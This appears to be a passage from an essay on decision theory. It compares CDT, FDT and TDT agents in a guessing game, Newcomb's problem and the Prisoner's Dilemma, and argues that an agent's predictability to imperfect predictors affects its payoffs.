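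In the third game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to guess two thirds of the average. A third of the agents guess at random. In the first round, FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right if the random guesses average 50, and CDT agents guess 23.68. The CDT agents guess too high because Topper has them ignore one another when they estimate the average. CDT doesn't require this. A causal decision theorist can predict what others will guess, including those who reason as she does, while believing that her own guess has no effect on theirs. If the CDT agents predicted one another's guesses in this way, both types would guess 20 and do equally well.

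### Being easy to read

*One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* questions the assumption, made in most of these examples, that the predictor forecasts everyone equally well. Real predictors make mistakes, and probably make more of them about some ways of deciding than about others. Even someone with your complete source code may not know exactly what you have observed. So the agents who do best may be those who are easy to predict, regardless of how well they choose.

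Suppose a predictor forecasts simple programs correctly 95% of the time and complicated ones 60% of the time. A program with the single instruction "take one box" earns $950,000 on average. A program that reaches the same decision after long reasoning earns $600,000 on average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose a player cooperates only when he is sure that his opponent will cooperate. A short conditional program gets a payoff of 2 against him, while a longer one that he can't follow gets 1, even if both would have cooperated with him.

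These problems aren't decision-determined, because two agents who make the same decision get different payoffs. Yudkowsky concedes that real hitchhikers face this kind of problem too, since some people blush more readily than others, and some sincerely believe they will pay but don't. So he can't promise that Gloria's choice is best in the case he uses to show that predictors matter in ordinary life.

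He maintains that CDT still gives the wrong expected utilities if how other people treat you depends even slightly on your disposition. But a small error often doesn't change the decision. For example, if Newcomb's predictor is right only 50.01% of the time, a TDT agent takes both boxes, like a CDT agent.

An agent who can edit her code before others read it can allow for their limited ability to understand it. CDT gives her a reason to make the code easier to read, because greater readability is an effect of the edit. She might even accept a program that makes slightly worse decisions if the people she deals with can understand it.
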